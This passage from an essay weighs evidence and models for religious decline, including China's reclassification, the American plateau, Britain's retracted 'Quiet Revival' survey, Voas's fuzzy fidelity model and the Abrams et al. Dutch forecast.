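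Religiously unaffiliated people are older than religious people worldwide largely because so many of them live in China and Japan, which have old populations. Within China, Japan and most countries of Europe and the Americas, they are younger than their religious compatriots. Sub-Saharan Africa, where nearly everyone has a religion, increased its share of the world's population by two percentage points in the decade. Every country could therefore become less religious while the world as a whole becomes more religious. This makes the religious share of the world's population a poor test of the claim that societies become less religious as they modernize, though it is a fair test of Wallace's prediction that religion would die out everywhere.

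### The recount of China

A world share of 24% would have looked far too high a few years earlier. Pew estimated in 2012 that 16.3% of the world's population was religiously unaffiliated in 2010, but its 2025 report gives 23.3% for the same year.

China accounts for most of the difference. Surveys there often fail to capture people's religious identity, so the demographers had previously used custom estimates, which counted about 52% of the population as unaffiliated. They now use questions about *zongjiao*, the Chinese term for religion in a formal, organized sense. Pew Research Center chose these questions because they most closely match those asked in other countries and are the easiest to compare over time within China. By this measure, 10% of people in China had a religion in 2020, the lowest share of any country in the study. People who take part in religious rituals but don't identify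 with a religion now count as unaffiliated.

Raising China's unaffiliated share from about 52% to about 90% reclassifies some 500 million people, or roughly 7% of the world's population in 2010, even though none of them had changed their religion. This reclassification accounts for nearly the whole revision and is almost eight times the actual change between 2010 and 2020.

Such a revision can make a good forecast look bad or a bad one look good. Someone who predicted in 2012 that the unaffiliated share of the world's population would still be 16.3% in 2020 would seem to be off by roughly eight points against the new figure of 24.2%, when the real error was about one point. Someone who expected half a billion people to abandon religion by 2020 would wrongly appear accurate. To score either forecast fairly, one has to compare the predicted change with the actual change in a single series,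 or restate the forecast from the revised starting level. Pew's own 2015 projection needs the same correction because it started from the old count.

The new count is better for measuring change, but the old one may have come closer to the number of Chinese people who take part in religion in some way.

### The American plateau

The religiously unaffiliated share of the US population began growing in the 1990s and kept growing for two more decades. According to Pew figures reported in Christianity Daily's *7 in 10 Americans Identify With a Religion* (2026), the share of Americans who identify with a religion fell from 83% in 2007 to 77% in 2014 and 71% in 2020, and was 70% in 2026. Since 2020 the share who pray daily has gone from 48% to 47%, and the share who call religion very important from 45% to 44%.

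Attendance has risen since 2020, but mainly because churches reopened. In the summer of 2020, 13% of adults had attended a service in person during the previous month, compared with 34% in June 2026. The share who had either attended in person or watched online or on television rose only from 41% to 45%. The American Time Use Survey, in which people describe what they did the day before, has data from before the pandemic. According to Pew Research Center's December 2025 report *Religion Holds Steady in America*, 21% of adults interviewed about a Sunday in 2019 had been to a service, compared with 14% in 2021 and 17% in 2024. Attendance had therefore only partly recovered.

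The plateau starts in 2020, when Pew began the survey series that shows it. Pew interviewed people by telephone in 2007 and 2014, but since 2020 most respondents have answered online or on paper. People tend to describe themselves as more religious to a live interviewer, so the change of method may explain part of the drop between 2014 and 2020. The General Social Survey can't be used to determine when the decline stopped, because its researchers also moved from face-to-face interviews to mostly online ones during the pandemic. Its 2022 and 2024 rounds used similar methods and found nearly the same levels of affiliation and daily prayer.

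PRRI (2026), an American research institute, surveyed a separate random sample of 40,000 adults throughout 2025 and found that 28% were unaffiliated, about the same as in 2024. But its earlier figures show that a short-term decline may not mark a turning point. The unaffiliated share fell from 25.5% in 2018 to 23.3% in 2020, which Christianity Daily cites as further evidence of stability, but it has since risen to 28%.

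Even if cohort replacement drives religious decline, the decline can seem to stop while older, more religious Americans are still dying, because replacement is slow. In six years about 7% of American adults die, and the number who turn 18 equals about 10% of the adult population. If 83% of those who die and 56% of those who turn 18 have a religion, the national share falls by about two points. The actual fall was one point, and sampling error could easily account for the difference.

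The decline therefore stopped mainly within generations. Pew Research Center reports that before 2020, people in every birth cohort had become less religious as they aged. Since then, religious identification has barely changed within cohorts. From 2020 to 2025, the share identifying with a religion went from 84% to 83% in the oldest cohort and from 57% to 55% among people born from 1995 to 2002. Less religious cohorts are probably still replacing more religious ones, but six years is too short to see the effect clearly in a national average.

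### The youngest American adults

Talk of an American religious revival concerns the youngest adults. *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults* (Cooperman, 2026) combines Pew surveys from 2025 and 2026. Among people born from 2004 to 2008, now about 18 to 22, 41% attend services at least monthly, compared with 33% of all adults. Among those born from 2000 to 2003, now about 23 to 26, only 27% do. This slightly older group also ranks lowest of all in prayer, the importance of religion and religious affiliation. The youngest adults stand out much less on those measures, as Religion Unplugged's *US Religious Attendance Holds Steady, With Mixed Results For Young Adults* (2026) points out, so the case for a revival depends on attendance alone.

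Similar gaps have appeared before and didn't last. In 2007, 52% of the youngest adults attended monthly, versus 49% of the next group up, but by 2014 they had fallen behind that group. The youngest adults of 2014 started five points ahead and were three points behind a decade later. A likely reason is that many 18-year-olds still live with their parents and go to church with them. In 2022, 56% of Americans aged 18 to 24 lived in their parents' home.

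These precedents are only a partial answer, because the present gap of 14 points is much wider than either. It could reflect a real change, but it could also be partly an accident of sampling, since people of that age are few and hard to reach. One of the surveys that Cooperman pooled included only 154 people born in 2003 or later.

Comparing today's young adults with earlier ones gives less support to the idea of a revival. *Pew: Religion 'stable' in US* (Catholic Standard, 2026) quotes the study's finding that people aged 18 to 22 are "no more religious today" than people that age were in 2014. Those aged 23 to 26 are less religious than people that age were in 2014, and both groups are significantly less religious than people of the same ages in 2007. Among the birth cohorts that can be followed over time, Cooperman found no clear evidence that any has become more religious in recent years.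 The youngest adults can't yet be followed in this way because they were children in 2020.

### Britain's "quiet revival"

In the census of England and Wales, the share of people who called themselves Christian fell from 72% in 2001 to 46% in 2021. The Bible Society, a Christian charity, therefore caused surprise in April 2025 when it announced that churches were growing rapidly. Its report *The Quiet Revival* compared surveys by the polling company YouGov from 2018 and 2024. Churchgoing had risen by 56%, according to the journalist Emma Fowle, and had apparently quadrupled among people aged 18 to 24.

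Surveys with random samples gave very different results. In Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* (early 2026), Conrad Hackett compared the claim with two long-running surveys of households picked at random from a list of all postal addresses.

| Survey | Measure | Group | 2018 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the Bible Society (opt-in, withdrawn) | Attends church monthly | All adults | 8% | 12% (2024) |
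| YouGov for the Bible Society (opt-in, withdrawn) | Attends church monthly | 18–24 | 4% | 16% (2024) |
| British Social Attitudes (random) | Christian and attends monthly | All adults | 12% | 9% (2024) |
| British Social Attitudes (random) | Christian and attends monthly | 18–34 | 8% | 6% (2024) |
| Labour Force Survey (random) | Identifies as Christian | All adults | 54% | 44% (2025) |
| Labour Force Survey (random) | Identifies as Christian | 18–34 | 37% | 28% (2025) |

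The British Social Attitudes survey has only a little over 3,000 respondents a year, of whom several hundred are under 35. A fall in churchgoing from 8% to 6% among them could be chance, but a tripling or quadrupling would have shown up even in a sample of that size. The Labour Force Survey, with more than 50,000 people in a typical quarter, leaves little doubt about the fall in belonging. Humanists UK's *Gen Z churchgoing is actually still declining* (2026) adds that the Church of England's and the Catholic Church's own attendance records contradict the claimed revival. Humanists UK campaigns against religious privilege and had a stake in the dispute, but the churches had no obvious motive to undercount their worshippers.

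Clergy who noticed younger congregations may have been right. According to Christian Today's *'Quiet revival' claims 'laid to rest' once and for all*, weekly attendance among people aged 70 and over has fallen from 18% to 9% since 2017. When older people stop coming, the average age of a congregation falls even if no young people join. NatCen, the research centre that runs the British Social Attitudes survey, thinks this is the more likely explanation. It found that 26% of Christians under 35 attend monthly, compared with an average of 36% in the three years before the pandemic.

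YouGov conceded in March 2026 that its 2024 sample was faulty. It reported in *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* that fraudulent respondents had made "a few points difference to the key result", a rise of only four points. The Bible Society withdrew the report on 26 March. Its chief executive, Paul Williams, wrote in *Bible Society withdraws its “Quiet Revival” report* (2026) that the society had repeatedly asked YouGov for assurances over 15 months and had received them. YouGov agrees that the society reported the figures accurately.

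The society still says Christianity is growing again in Britain, according to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026). YouGov promised to repeat the survey with tighter checks and fieldwork by early summer 2026, but the results don't seem to be out yet. The best evidence so far is that there was no national revival, though particular churches may well have grown.

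### How an opt-in sample can create a revival

People join opt-in panels through advertisements or email lists, usually to earn small rewards. Some click through the questions as fast as possible, and some hold several accounts or live outside the country being surveyed. Mbakwe reports in *‘Frustrating and disappointing’: Apology as ‘quiet revival’ stats found to be flawed* that YouGov has software to remove such respondents but had not switched on part of it because of human error.

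Careless answers distort survey results most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 6% of young adults go to church every month, but 20% of the young adults in a sample are bogus respondents who tick "yes" half the time. The genuine 80% add about 5 percentage points to the reported rate and the bogus 20% add 10, so the pollster reports 15%. If the true rate among older people is also 6% but only 2% of older respondents are bogus, the pollster reports 7% for them. Young adults then appear about twice as likely to attend as older people, even though the true rates are the same.

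The assumption that bogus respondents cluster among the young is realistic. In one test that Pew Research Center describes, 12% of young opt-in respondents said they were licensed to pilot a nuclear submarine, compared with 1% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov explains that fraudsters pose as members of groups that pollsters find hard to reach because they expect this to bring them more surveys and rewards. The Bible Society's survey was especially vulnerable to this fraud because it set combined quotas for age and ethnicity to represent young people from ethnic minorities properly.

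A constant error would have inflated both surveys and largely cancelled out when the Bible Society compared them. But YouGov says that fraud has increased in recent years, and the comparison can't distinguish a rise in fraud from a rise in religion. The problem may get worse, because the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that language models can complete opt-in surveys under several invented identities while passing vendors' checks.

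Other opt-in polls also suggested a revival, but all these polls recruited people in a similar way and could share the same fault. In YouGov's own tracker, belief in God among 18- to 24-year-olds rose from 16% in mid-2021 to 45% in January 2025, and a charity's poll found younger adults far keener than older ones to attend Christmas services. In the United States, opt-in surveys by the polling group Barna also found churchgoing rising among young adults, while surveys with random samples found no clear increase.

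Some newer British evidence may have the same problem. Mbah, in *Christian beliefs increasingly unfamiliar to British public, research finds*, describes a January 2026 survey in which 28% of evangelicals said they had begun attending church as adults within the past year or two. The researchers classified people as evangelical if they strongly agreed with four statements, one of which was that salvation comes through Jesus alone. Yet 71% of the new evangelicals agreed that God accepts the worship of all religions. The researchers think these are newcomers who haven't yet sorted out their beliefs, and they may be right. But respondents who agree with every statement would also be classified as evangelical and contradict themselves in this way. The new evangelicals were also disproportionately young to middle-aged, male and from ethnic minorities, which overlaps with the groups where YouGov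 found most of the fraud.

Random samples can also be biased. Only 30% of the people Pew invited to its 2026 reference survey took part, and if religious people were more willing to answer, the results overstate how religious the public is. But people can't volunteer for such a survey or enter it repeatedly, and researchers can check the work because the full data are public, unlike those from the British opt-in polls.

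### Causes, private belief and the length of a plateau

Surveys show when a change happened far better than why it happened. The American plateau coincides with a pandemic, a change in survey methods and the end of two decades in which many loosely attached Christians stopped calling themselves Christian. Most of those inclined to leave may already have left, or the pandemic may have made some people hold on to their faith. Repeated national surveys would look much the same in either case. Pew Research Center also finds lower religious affiliation in countries with longer lives, more schooling and higher incomes, but this worldwide correlation does not show whether wealth weakens religion or something else affects both.

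Belief is harder to measure than belonging, partly because some people have no settled opinion to report. In the survey that Mbah describes, 39% of British adults didn't know whether they agreed with the doctrine of the Trinity. "Don't know" answers had become considerably more common since 2018, while outright denial of the resurrection and of hell appears to have declined. A pollster who offered only "yes" and "no" would have had to count undecided people as believers or unbelievers.

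Attendance among the youngest adults will be a good test of forecasts about how long the American plateau will last. People born from 2004 to 2008 will be about 23 to 27 by 2031. If around 41% of them still attend services monthly, they will have broken the pattern of earlier young adults, and cohort replacement will slow or even reverse the decline in churchgoing. If the figure is nearer 27%, their high attendance in 2026 will have been mostly due to living at home.

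## Comparing generations within countries

The strongest modern version of the secularization thesis is based on cohort replacement. It holds that parents pass on a little less religion than they received. In *The Rise and Fall of Fuzzy Fidelity in Europe*, David Voas (2009) specified the path this decline follows and how long it takes.

### The rise and fall of fuzzy fidelity

Voas combined answers from the 2002–2003 European Social Survey about affiliation, attendance, prayer, the importance of religion and self-rated religiousness into one scale. In all 21 European countries he examined, younger generations scored lower than older ones. Young Italians scored closer to older Swedes than to Italians of their grandparents' generation. In most of the countries, the gap between the grandparents' and grandchildren's generations was about the same size.

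He then sorted people into three groups. Religious people rated their own religiousness at 6 or more out of 10, and either attended services monthly or considered religion fairly important. Secular people rated both their religiousness and the importance of religion at 2 or less, and prayed and attended services no more often than on major holidays. The third group, about half of Europeans, was everyone else. Voas calls their casual loyalty to tradition "fuzzy fidelity". Most of them named a religion, and many might marry in church or believe in "something out there". But outside the most religious countries, few thought religion mattered much in their lives.

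Voas thinks the people in this fuzzy middle group, or at least their families, are leaving religion. Other sociologists took the group's size as evidence that Europeans still wanted some kind of religion and would continue to want it. Voas bases his model on a single assumption, that people stop being religious faster than they become wholly secular. The population starts as 95% religious, 4% fuzzy and 1% secular. Over about 200 years, the religious share falls along an S-shaped curve and the secular share rises along a slightly slower one.

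Stolz describes the same process through families. Some children of religious parents become fuzzy, and some children of fuzzy parents become secular. In the invented example below, these shares are 25% and 15%. No children become more religious than their parents, all groups have the same birth rate, and a generation lasts 25 years.

| Years since the start | Religious | Fuzzy | Secular |
|---|---|---|---|
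| 0 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 50 | 53% | 41% | 6% |
| 100 | 30% | 51% | 19% |
| 150 | 17% | 49% | 34% |
| 200 | 10% | 42% | 48% |

In the example, the fuzzy share levels off at about half, around the time secular people begin to outnumber religious ones, and then falls, even though no adult loses faith.

Voas had about 60 years of birth cohorts for each country from the survey. He placed each country where it fitted best on the 200-year curve, which put Greece near the beginning and the Czech Republic near the end. By Stolz's reading, Greece is some 150 years behind. Choosing the best position for every country makes a good fit easier, but a country with many religious people, many secular people and few in between would not fit anywhere. France and Denmark fitted poorly. In France, the religious share had fallen little in recent decades, while the secular share had grown as the fuzzy share shrank.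 Denmark had more fuzzy and fewer secular people than Voas expected. Ireland and Spain had also changed faster than the model predicted, and Austria and Italy more slowly.

All this assumes that young people will stay less religious as they age. Voas points out that religiosity falls smoothly from one birth year to the next, without the jumps we would expect if marriage or parenthood made people devout. Surveys repeated over many years are better evidence. *Modeling Fuzzy Fidelity*, a later study, simulated individuals under several explanations for religious decline and compared the results with nine rounds of the European Social Survey. Weaker transmission of religion to each new cohort explained the data best.

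### Participation, then importance, then belonging

Voas's model doesn't explain why young and old differ on different measures in different countries. They differ in attendance in Senegal, only in belonging in the Netherlands, in attendance, the importance of religion and belonging in Portugal, and little on any of the three in Tanzania. Stolz and colleagues propose that these countries are at successive points in one process. In their account, generations first give up public worship, which takes the most time and effort. Religion then becomes less important in their personal lives, and they drop the label last because keeping it takes almost no effort. Parents who still teach religion but have stopped practising it are also less convincing to their children, because people more readily believe those who back up their words with effort or sacrifice.

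The researchers tested this sequence on Pew surveys from 2008 to 2023. They combined the national levels of participation, importance and belonging into one score for how secular a country is, which captured 88% of the variation in the three. Then they checked how the gaps between adults under 40 and older adults varied with that score. In Senegal, one of the most religious countries, Hackett reports that 78% of older adults attend weekly, 14 points more than younger adults, but nearly everyone of any age identifies as Muslim and considers religion very important. Denmark is near the secular end, and its young and old differ almost only in belonging. The United States and many other countries in the Americas and Asia are in between, with gaps on all three measures.

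Stolz and colleagues also fitted an S-shaped curve to each measure and calculated how secular a country is when that measure falls to 50%. In the table, zero is roughly the average country, and higher numbers mean more secular countries.

| Data | Participation | Importance | Belonging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 111 countries, aged 40 and over | −0.37 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Pew, 111 countries, under 40 | −0.53 | −0.15 | 0.81 |
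| World and European Values Surveys, 58 countries, aged 40 and over | −0.48 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| World and European Values Surveys, 58 countries, under 40 | −0.68 | −0.06 | 0.76 |
| The same surveys over time, 17 countries, all adults | −0.56 | −0.28 | 0.74 |

Participation passes the halfway point first and belonging last in every row, and younger adults pass each point earlier than their elders.

The last row comes from the only test that follows countries through time. It covers 17 countries that were included in the values surveys at least five times between 1981 and 2022. Because 40 years is a small part of the supposed transition, the researchers assumed that all countries move at the same constant speed, and calculated the speed that best joined the countries' separate segments into one transition. That speed implies a transition of nearly 250 years, somewhat longer than Voas's. Argentina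 and Australia fitted almost perfectly, but South Africa became more religious on all three measures. Of those measures, belonging fitted worst overall.

### Countries as stages in time

Treating today's countries as stages in one sequence assumes that Senegal will come to resemble today's United States and later today's Denmark. European history supports this order, since attendance began to fall in the nineteenth century, the importance of religion fell later, and belonging began to fall in the 1960s. But no African country has reached even the middle of the sequence, and no traditionally Muslim country in the data has reached the third step. Across Africa as a whole, the difference between young and old was not statistically significant for participation or importance. Hackett accepts that Muslim-majority countries and India may stay as they are for a long time.

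The age gaps are also weaker evidence for a sequence than they appear. In the average country in the Pew data, 88% of people belong to a religion, 54% call it very important and 40% attend weekly. Young and old can hardly differ in belonging where 99% of people belong, or in attendance where only 5% attend. If young people everywhere were slightly less religious in every respect, the gap would therefore appear in attendance in the most religious countries and in belonging in the least religious ones, even if no country ever moved from the first pattern to the second.

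An old objection to comparing generations is that people become more religious as they age. Stolz and colleagues reply that a critic would have to explain why age raises attendance in very religious countries but affiliation in secular ones, and they doubt that anyone would try. But there is an explanation: age groups can't differ much in affiliation where nearly everyone is affiliated, or in attendance where almost no one attends. Studies that follow the same birth cohorts for decades, as researchers have done in several Western countries, answer the objection better. Stolz and colleagues concede that the evidence for cohort effects is weaker elsewhere.

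### The exceptions

The largest group of exceptions is eastern post-communist countries with Orthodox or Muslim traditions, such as Russia, Serbia, Georgia and Tajikistan. Age gaps there are small, and in some of these countries the young are more religious than the old. Catholic and Protestant post-communist countries such as Poland, Lithuania and Slovakia fit the pattern fairly well. Stolz and colleagues attribute the difference to communist repression followed by a nationalist religious revival, which they expect to be temporary. They may be right, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results for these countries, so the same results can't count as evidence for it. They first made one statistical adjustment for all post-communist countries, then restricted it to the eastern ones because that fitted better.

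Israel deviates for another reason. Many older Israelis are secular immigrants, while a large share of the young are children of Orthodox and ultra-Orthodox Jews, who have more children than secular Jews do. A religious minority with large families can therefore cancel out a decline between generations. This can happen in any country where religious and secular birth rates differ enough, and a model based only on what parents pass on will not predict it.

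In the most religious African countries, including Ethiopia, Nigeria, Niger and Mali, young people are almost as religious as their elders, or more so. The paper counts this in the model's favour because it considers that these countries have not yet entered the transition. In Vietnam, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong, young people are less religious, relative to their elders, than the model predicts.

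Stolz and colleagues accept that differences in birth rates could make the world as a whole more religious in the short to medium term. They expect a worldwide decline only in the long run, and only if the transition continues.

### The argument over the United States

For decades, critics of the secularization thesis offered the United States as their best counterexample, because it was rich, modern and religious. Voas and Chaves (2015), in *Is the United States a Counterexample to the Secularization Thesis?*, replied that its level of religiosity mattered less than its direction. They compared it with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and split the change in each country into two parts with a simple equation:

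religiosity = a + b × survey year + c × birth year

Multiplying *c* by the change in the population's average birth year gives the effect of cohort replacement. Multiplying *b* by the number of years between the first and last surveys gives the change within cohorts. In Britain, cohort replacement alone would have lowered religious affiliation by 21.3 percentage points over three decades, and affiliation actually fell by 20.2 points. Cohort replacement accounted for about three-quarters of the decline in Australia and a little over half in New Zealand and Canada.

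In the United States, cohort replacement alone would have cut the share of people with a strong religious affiliation by about 18 points over four decades, and monthly attendance by about 15. The actual declines were smaller because Americans in every cohort became more religious during the 1980s. After 1988, replacement accounted for nearly all of the decline in attendance. Belief was also weakening through cohort replacement. In 2014, 68% of Americans aged 65 and over had no doubt that God exists, compared with 45% of those aged 18 to 30.

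Upbringing had changed as well. Among Americans born before 1935, 72% recalled attending services nearly every week at age 11 or 12, compared with 58% of those born since 1965. Their parents' attendance had fallen less, from 61% to 56% for mothers and from 48% to 41% for fathers, so parents' own habits can't fully explain the change. Stolz suggests that children now have more say, and quotes a mother whose children preferred "dancing or swimming" to confirmation class. *Cohort Succession, Intergenerational Transmission, and the Decline of Religion* (Brauer, 2019) compared generations of the same American families. Individual and family characteristics explained the decline in attendance between parents and children, but not much of the decline in how religious they considered themselves.

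Voas and Chaves could not rule out every alternative explanation. A person's age is the survey year minus the birth year, so no equation can separate the effects of age, period and cohort without an extra assumption. People might become more religious as they age while changes in society make everyone less religious, but the two effects would have to almost exactly cancel out for decades, in one country after another, which is hard to believe.

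Schnabel and Bock (2017), in *The Persistent and Exceptional Intensity of American Religion*, accepted that average religiosity was falling but argued that only moderate religion was declining. Strong affiliation, attendance more than once a week, prayer several times a day, belief that the Bible is literally true, and membership of evangelical churches all held steady from 1989 to 2016, while the share of Americans without a religion tripled. Intense religion was shrinking or already rare in comparable countries, so the United States was becoming increasingly unusual in this respect.

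Voas and Chaves (2018), in *Even Intense Religiosity Is Declining in the United States*, answered that intense religion was shrinking too, but so slowly that the decline showed only in data going back to the 1970s and with more indicators. Schnabel and Bock (2018), in *The Continuing Persistence of Intense Religion in the United States*, objected that a straight line through those decades slopes downward mainly because of a temporary rise under President Reagan. Once they adjusted for that rise, frequent prayer and evangelical affiliation were increasing. Belief in a literal Bible was falling slightly among people born in the United States, but not when they included immigrants. Voas and Chaves replied in the journal's online comments that some of their starting figures predated Reagan's presidency and that the decline was still visible.

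The papers' results differ less than their titles suggest. In Schnabel and Bock's adjusted results, the odds of having a strong affiliation fall by about 0.2% a year, just short of statistical significance. At that rate, a group making up 40% of the population would shrink to about 38% in four decades. Whether one calls this persistence or very slow decline hardly affects a forecast for the next 20 years. The distinction matters more for the secular transition, because Voas expects the religious share to fall first and furthest. His religious category is much broader than Schnabel and Bock's, so it could shrink for a long time while the strongly affiliated share stayed stable. But if that share never shrank, the United States would remain far more religious than his model allows.

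Brauer (2018), in *The Surprising Predictable Decline of Religion in the United States*, ran the first statistical test of the model on American data and supported Voas on the broader categories. The United States closely fitted the European path, and Stolz places it behind Austria and ahead of Finland. It fitted less well in the later comparison of 111 countries because young Americans were too secular compared with their elders, the opposite of what believers in American exceptionalism would expect.

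Voas and Chaves have the better case on the main point. Successive American generations have become less religious, as in other Western countries, and critics of Voas and Chaves agree that average religiosity is falling. Schnabel and Bock are right that strong religious commitment has held up far better than moderate commitment. They add that for this to last, the intensely religious may need to keep having more children than other people. Voas and Chaves say they are describing a regularity, not predicting America's future.

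### What would count against the model

The model describes a process that takes two centuries, so it is hard to refute in one lifetime, but it does rule out some outcomes. Voas proposed the clearest test. If fuzzy fidelity were a lasting form of religion, the middle group should keep growing or stay large. He predicts that it will start to shrink soon after secular people outnumber religious ones. In the 2002–2003 data, the group was already shrinking in France, Norway, Sweden, Hungary and the Czech Republic, and he expected the United Kingdom to follow soon. If half of the Britons born in this century are still fuzzy in middle age, and so are half of their children, his prediction about the middle group will have been wrong.

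The first stage can be tested in Senegal. In a little over 20 years, everyone who was under 40 in the Pew survey will be over 40. If about 78% of them then attend weekly, as their elders did in the survey, the gap was an effect of age. If the figure is still near 64%, cohort replacement is under way. Evidence would also count against the order of decline proposed by Stolz and colleagues if, in several countries where affiliation and attendance were both still high, younger generations first stopped identifying with a religion and kept attending as often as their parents.

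It is harder to judge whether a revival counts against the model. A brief one, like the American revival of the 1980s, is consistent with it, and the plateau since 2020 is far too short to refute it. But the model would be seriously wrong if two successive generations of Americans were as religious in middle age as their parents had been, or if a revival in the eastern post-communist countries lasted. If the upswing there is as temporary as Stolz and colleagues think, people who grew up well after the Soviet collapse should raise children who are less religious than they are.

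The model is weakest on when the transition starts. Stolz and colleagues write that a country enters it at "a certain threshold of modernization", but they don't specify the threshold, and Stolz admits that nobody has satisfactorily explained what triggers the transition. Nigeria could therefore grow rich and remain devout for a century, and a defender could still say that its transition hadn't begun. To make the forecast testable there, its proponents would have to name in advance a level of income or schooling by which young Nigerians should be attending services less often than their parents.

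## Mathematical and demographic projections

In *A mathematical model of social group competition*, Abrams, Yaple and Wiener (2010) argued that religion was heading for extinction in several secular societies. In *The future size of religiously affiliated and unaffiliated populations*, Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues (2015) concluded that people without a religion would become a smaller share of humanity by 2050, and criticized the earlier model for leaving out births and ages. Both forecasts could come true, since the first concerns secular countries and the second the whole world. But both teams underestimated how many people would leave religion in the decade after 2010.

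### Two groups competing for members

Abrams and colleagues divide a society into a share with no religion, *x*, and a religious share, 1 − *x*. The "perceived utility" of having no religion, *u*, is a number between 0 and 1 that covers social, economic and political advantages as well as moral or spiritual fit. The utility of religion is 1 − *u*, so a gain in appeal for one side is an equal loss for the other.

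The team assumes that a group attracts more people the larger it is and the more useful it seems. In the version behind their forecasts, a religious person's chance of leaving religion in a given year is *cxu*, where *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace. An unaffiliated person's chance of taking up a religion is *c*(1 − *x*)(1 − *u*). To find the yearly change in the unaffiliated share, multiply each chance by the share of people who face it, then subtract the joiners from the leavers:

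dx/dt = (1 − x) · cxu − x · c(1 − x)(1 − u)

Both terms contain cx(1 − x). Taking it out leaves u − (1 − u), which is 2u − 1:

dx/dt = cx(1 − x)(2u − 1)

While both groups have members, *c*, *x* and 1 − *x* are all positive, so the direction of change depends only on *u*. If *u* stays above one half, the unaffiliated share rises every year toward 100%, however small it was at the start, and if *u* stays below one half, the share falls toward zero. Growth follows an S-shaped curve and is fastest when the two groups are equal in size. With the team's values for the Netherlands, the unaffiliated share would not reach 99% until about 2213.

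The team fitted this equation to 85 series of census data from Australia, Austria, Canada, the Czech Republic, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Switzerland. None of these countries is in Africa, Asia or Latin America. The best-fitting value of *u* was 0.56 for the Netherlands, 0.58 for Vienna, 0.63 for the Åland islands of Finland and 0.70 for the Swiss canton of Schwyz. The team chose each *u* to make the curve match past growth, not by asking people how useful they found religion, so *u* measures how fast people were leaving and can't explain why they left.

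### The Dutch forecast

Abrams and colleagues forecast that nearly 70% of the Dutch would be unaffiliated by mid-century. Their equation also implies a figure for 2020, which is easiest to calculate from the odds, *x*/(1 − *x*), because these grow at a constant rate of *c*(2*u* − 1) a year. With *c* at about 0.2 and *u* at 0.56, the rate is 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024, or about 2.4% a year.

*Toenemende onkerkelijkheid* (2009), an article from the national statistics office, CBS, reports that 42% of the Dutch had no church affiliation in 2008. The odds were 0.42/0.58, or 0.72. Twelve years of growth raise them to 0.97, or an unaffiliated share of 49% in 2020. The same calculation gives 66% for 2050, a little below the published 69%, probably because *c* is rounded and the fitted curve need not pass exactly through 42% in 2008. Working backwards from 69% in 2050 gives 52% for 2020.

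The simple baselines require earlier figures. About 2% of the Dutch were unaffiliated around 1900. *De religieuze kaart van Nederland, 2010–2013* (Schmeets, 2014) reports that 60% of adults belonged to a religious group in 1997–1999, which leaves 40% unaffiliated.

| Method | Unaffiliated share of the Dutch in 2020 |
|---|---|
| No change since 2008 | 42% |
| Straight line through 1998 and 2008 | 44% |
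| Straight line through 1900 and 2008 | 46% |
| Model, starting from 42% in 2008 | 49% |
| Model, working back from 69% in 2050 | 52% |
| Actual, Pew | 54% |
| Actual, CBS | 55% |

The 55% figure comes from CBS's *Almost 6 in 10 Dutch people do not have a religious affiliation*, and the 54% figure from Pew Research Center. The model predicted a rise of 7 points from 2008, and the actual rise was 12 or 13. Abrams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction and a little over half of the rise, and did better than the simple baselines.

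But the S shape of their curve did not make the forecast more accurate. At 42%, the model's curve rises by 0.58 percentage points a year. A straight line with that slope reaches 49% in 2020 and 67% in 2050, almost exactly the same as the curve, because an S-curve is nearly straight around its midpoint. The model did better than the line through 1998 and 2008 because the team had fitted it to a longer history, including decades when the Dutch left their churches faster than around the turn of the century. We therefore can't yet tell from the Dutch data whether the unaffiliated share follows an S-curve, let alone whether religion will disappear.

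Part of the error could come from a change of survey. In 2010 the statistics office began asking about religion in its much larger labour force survey, and the unaffiliated share was 45%, three points higher than in 2008. Starting the model from 45% in 2010 gives 51% for 2020, still about four points too low. Schmeets also found that the office's other surveys gave similar results, so the new survey is unlikely to explain most of the error.

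The more serious problem is that the model holds *u* constant. To reproduce the Dutch figures, *u* would have to be about 0.52 from 1998 to 2008, rise to about 0.61 from 2008 to 2020, and then fall to about 0.51, because the unaffiliated share has nearly stopped growing. It was between 57% and 58% in 2021 and 58% in 2025, according to CBS's *Limburg is the only province where most people still identify as religious* (2026). Abrams and colleagues acknowledged that perceived utility might change abruptly and that their model did not allow for this.

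Their forecast for 2050 may still prove nearly right, even though the Dutch left religion in bursts rather than at the steady rate the model assumed. Starting from the actual level in 2020, the model's growth rate gives 58% for 2025, which matches the actual figure, and about 72% for 2050.

Dutch provinces are a harder test. If *u* were the same everywhere, the unaffiliated share should grow fastest where it is near 50%. In 2013 Groningen was closer to 50% than Limburg, with 63% unaffiliated compared with 22%. But by 2021–2025 the share had risen by only 3 points in Groningen, to 66%, and by 20 points in Limburg, to 42%. Abrams and colleagues would fit a separate, much higher *u* for Limburg. That would reproduce the figures, but nobody could have used the model in 2013 to predict which province would change.

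### How religion could survive in the same equations

The prediction of extinction also depends on how strongly a group's size affects its appeal. In the general version of the model, the chance of leaving religion is c·xᵃ·u. If *a* is 1, a group's pull is proportional to its size. If *a* is below 1, a small group keeps more of its appeal, and the two groups settle into a permanent balance. If *a* is above 1, either group can take over, depending on their starting sizes.

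Abrams and colleagues set *a* at 1, partly for simplicity and partly because the fit was best near there. The fit worsened only slowly on either side, though, and a small change in *a* greatly changes the long-run outcome. If *a* were 0.8 and *u* still 0.56, the Dutch unaffiliated share would reach about 51% in 2020, close to the original forecast, but it would stop growing at 77%, leaving nearly a quarter of the population religious forever. They note that a small group could survive in this way, or if the model's assumptions fail once nearly everyone belongs to one group.

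The team tested the objection that religious people mostly know other religious people. They simulated 500 people in two cliques, with each person influenced only by people they knew. Even when ties within a clique were 100 times as common as ties between cliques, one group eventually took over, as in the simple model, although the isolation delayed it.

Everyone in the simulation had the same *u*, but religion's appeal seems to vary considerably across the Netherlands. In the fishing town of Urk, 98% of adults belonged to a religious group in 2010–2013 and 94% attended services at least monthly. Schmeets found that regular attendance in Urk and eight other municipalities was at least five percentage points higher than in 1997–2009. If *u* is below one half in Urk, the equation predicts that the unaffiliated, not the religious, will die out there.

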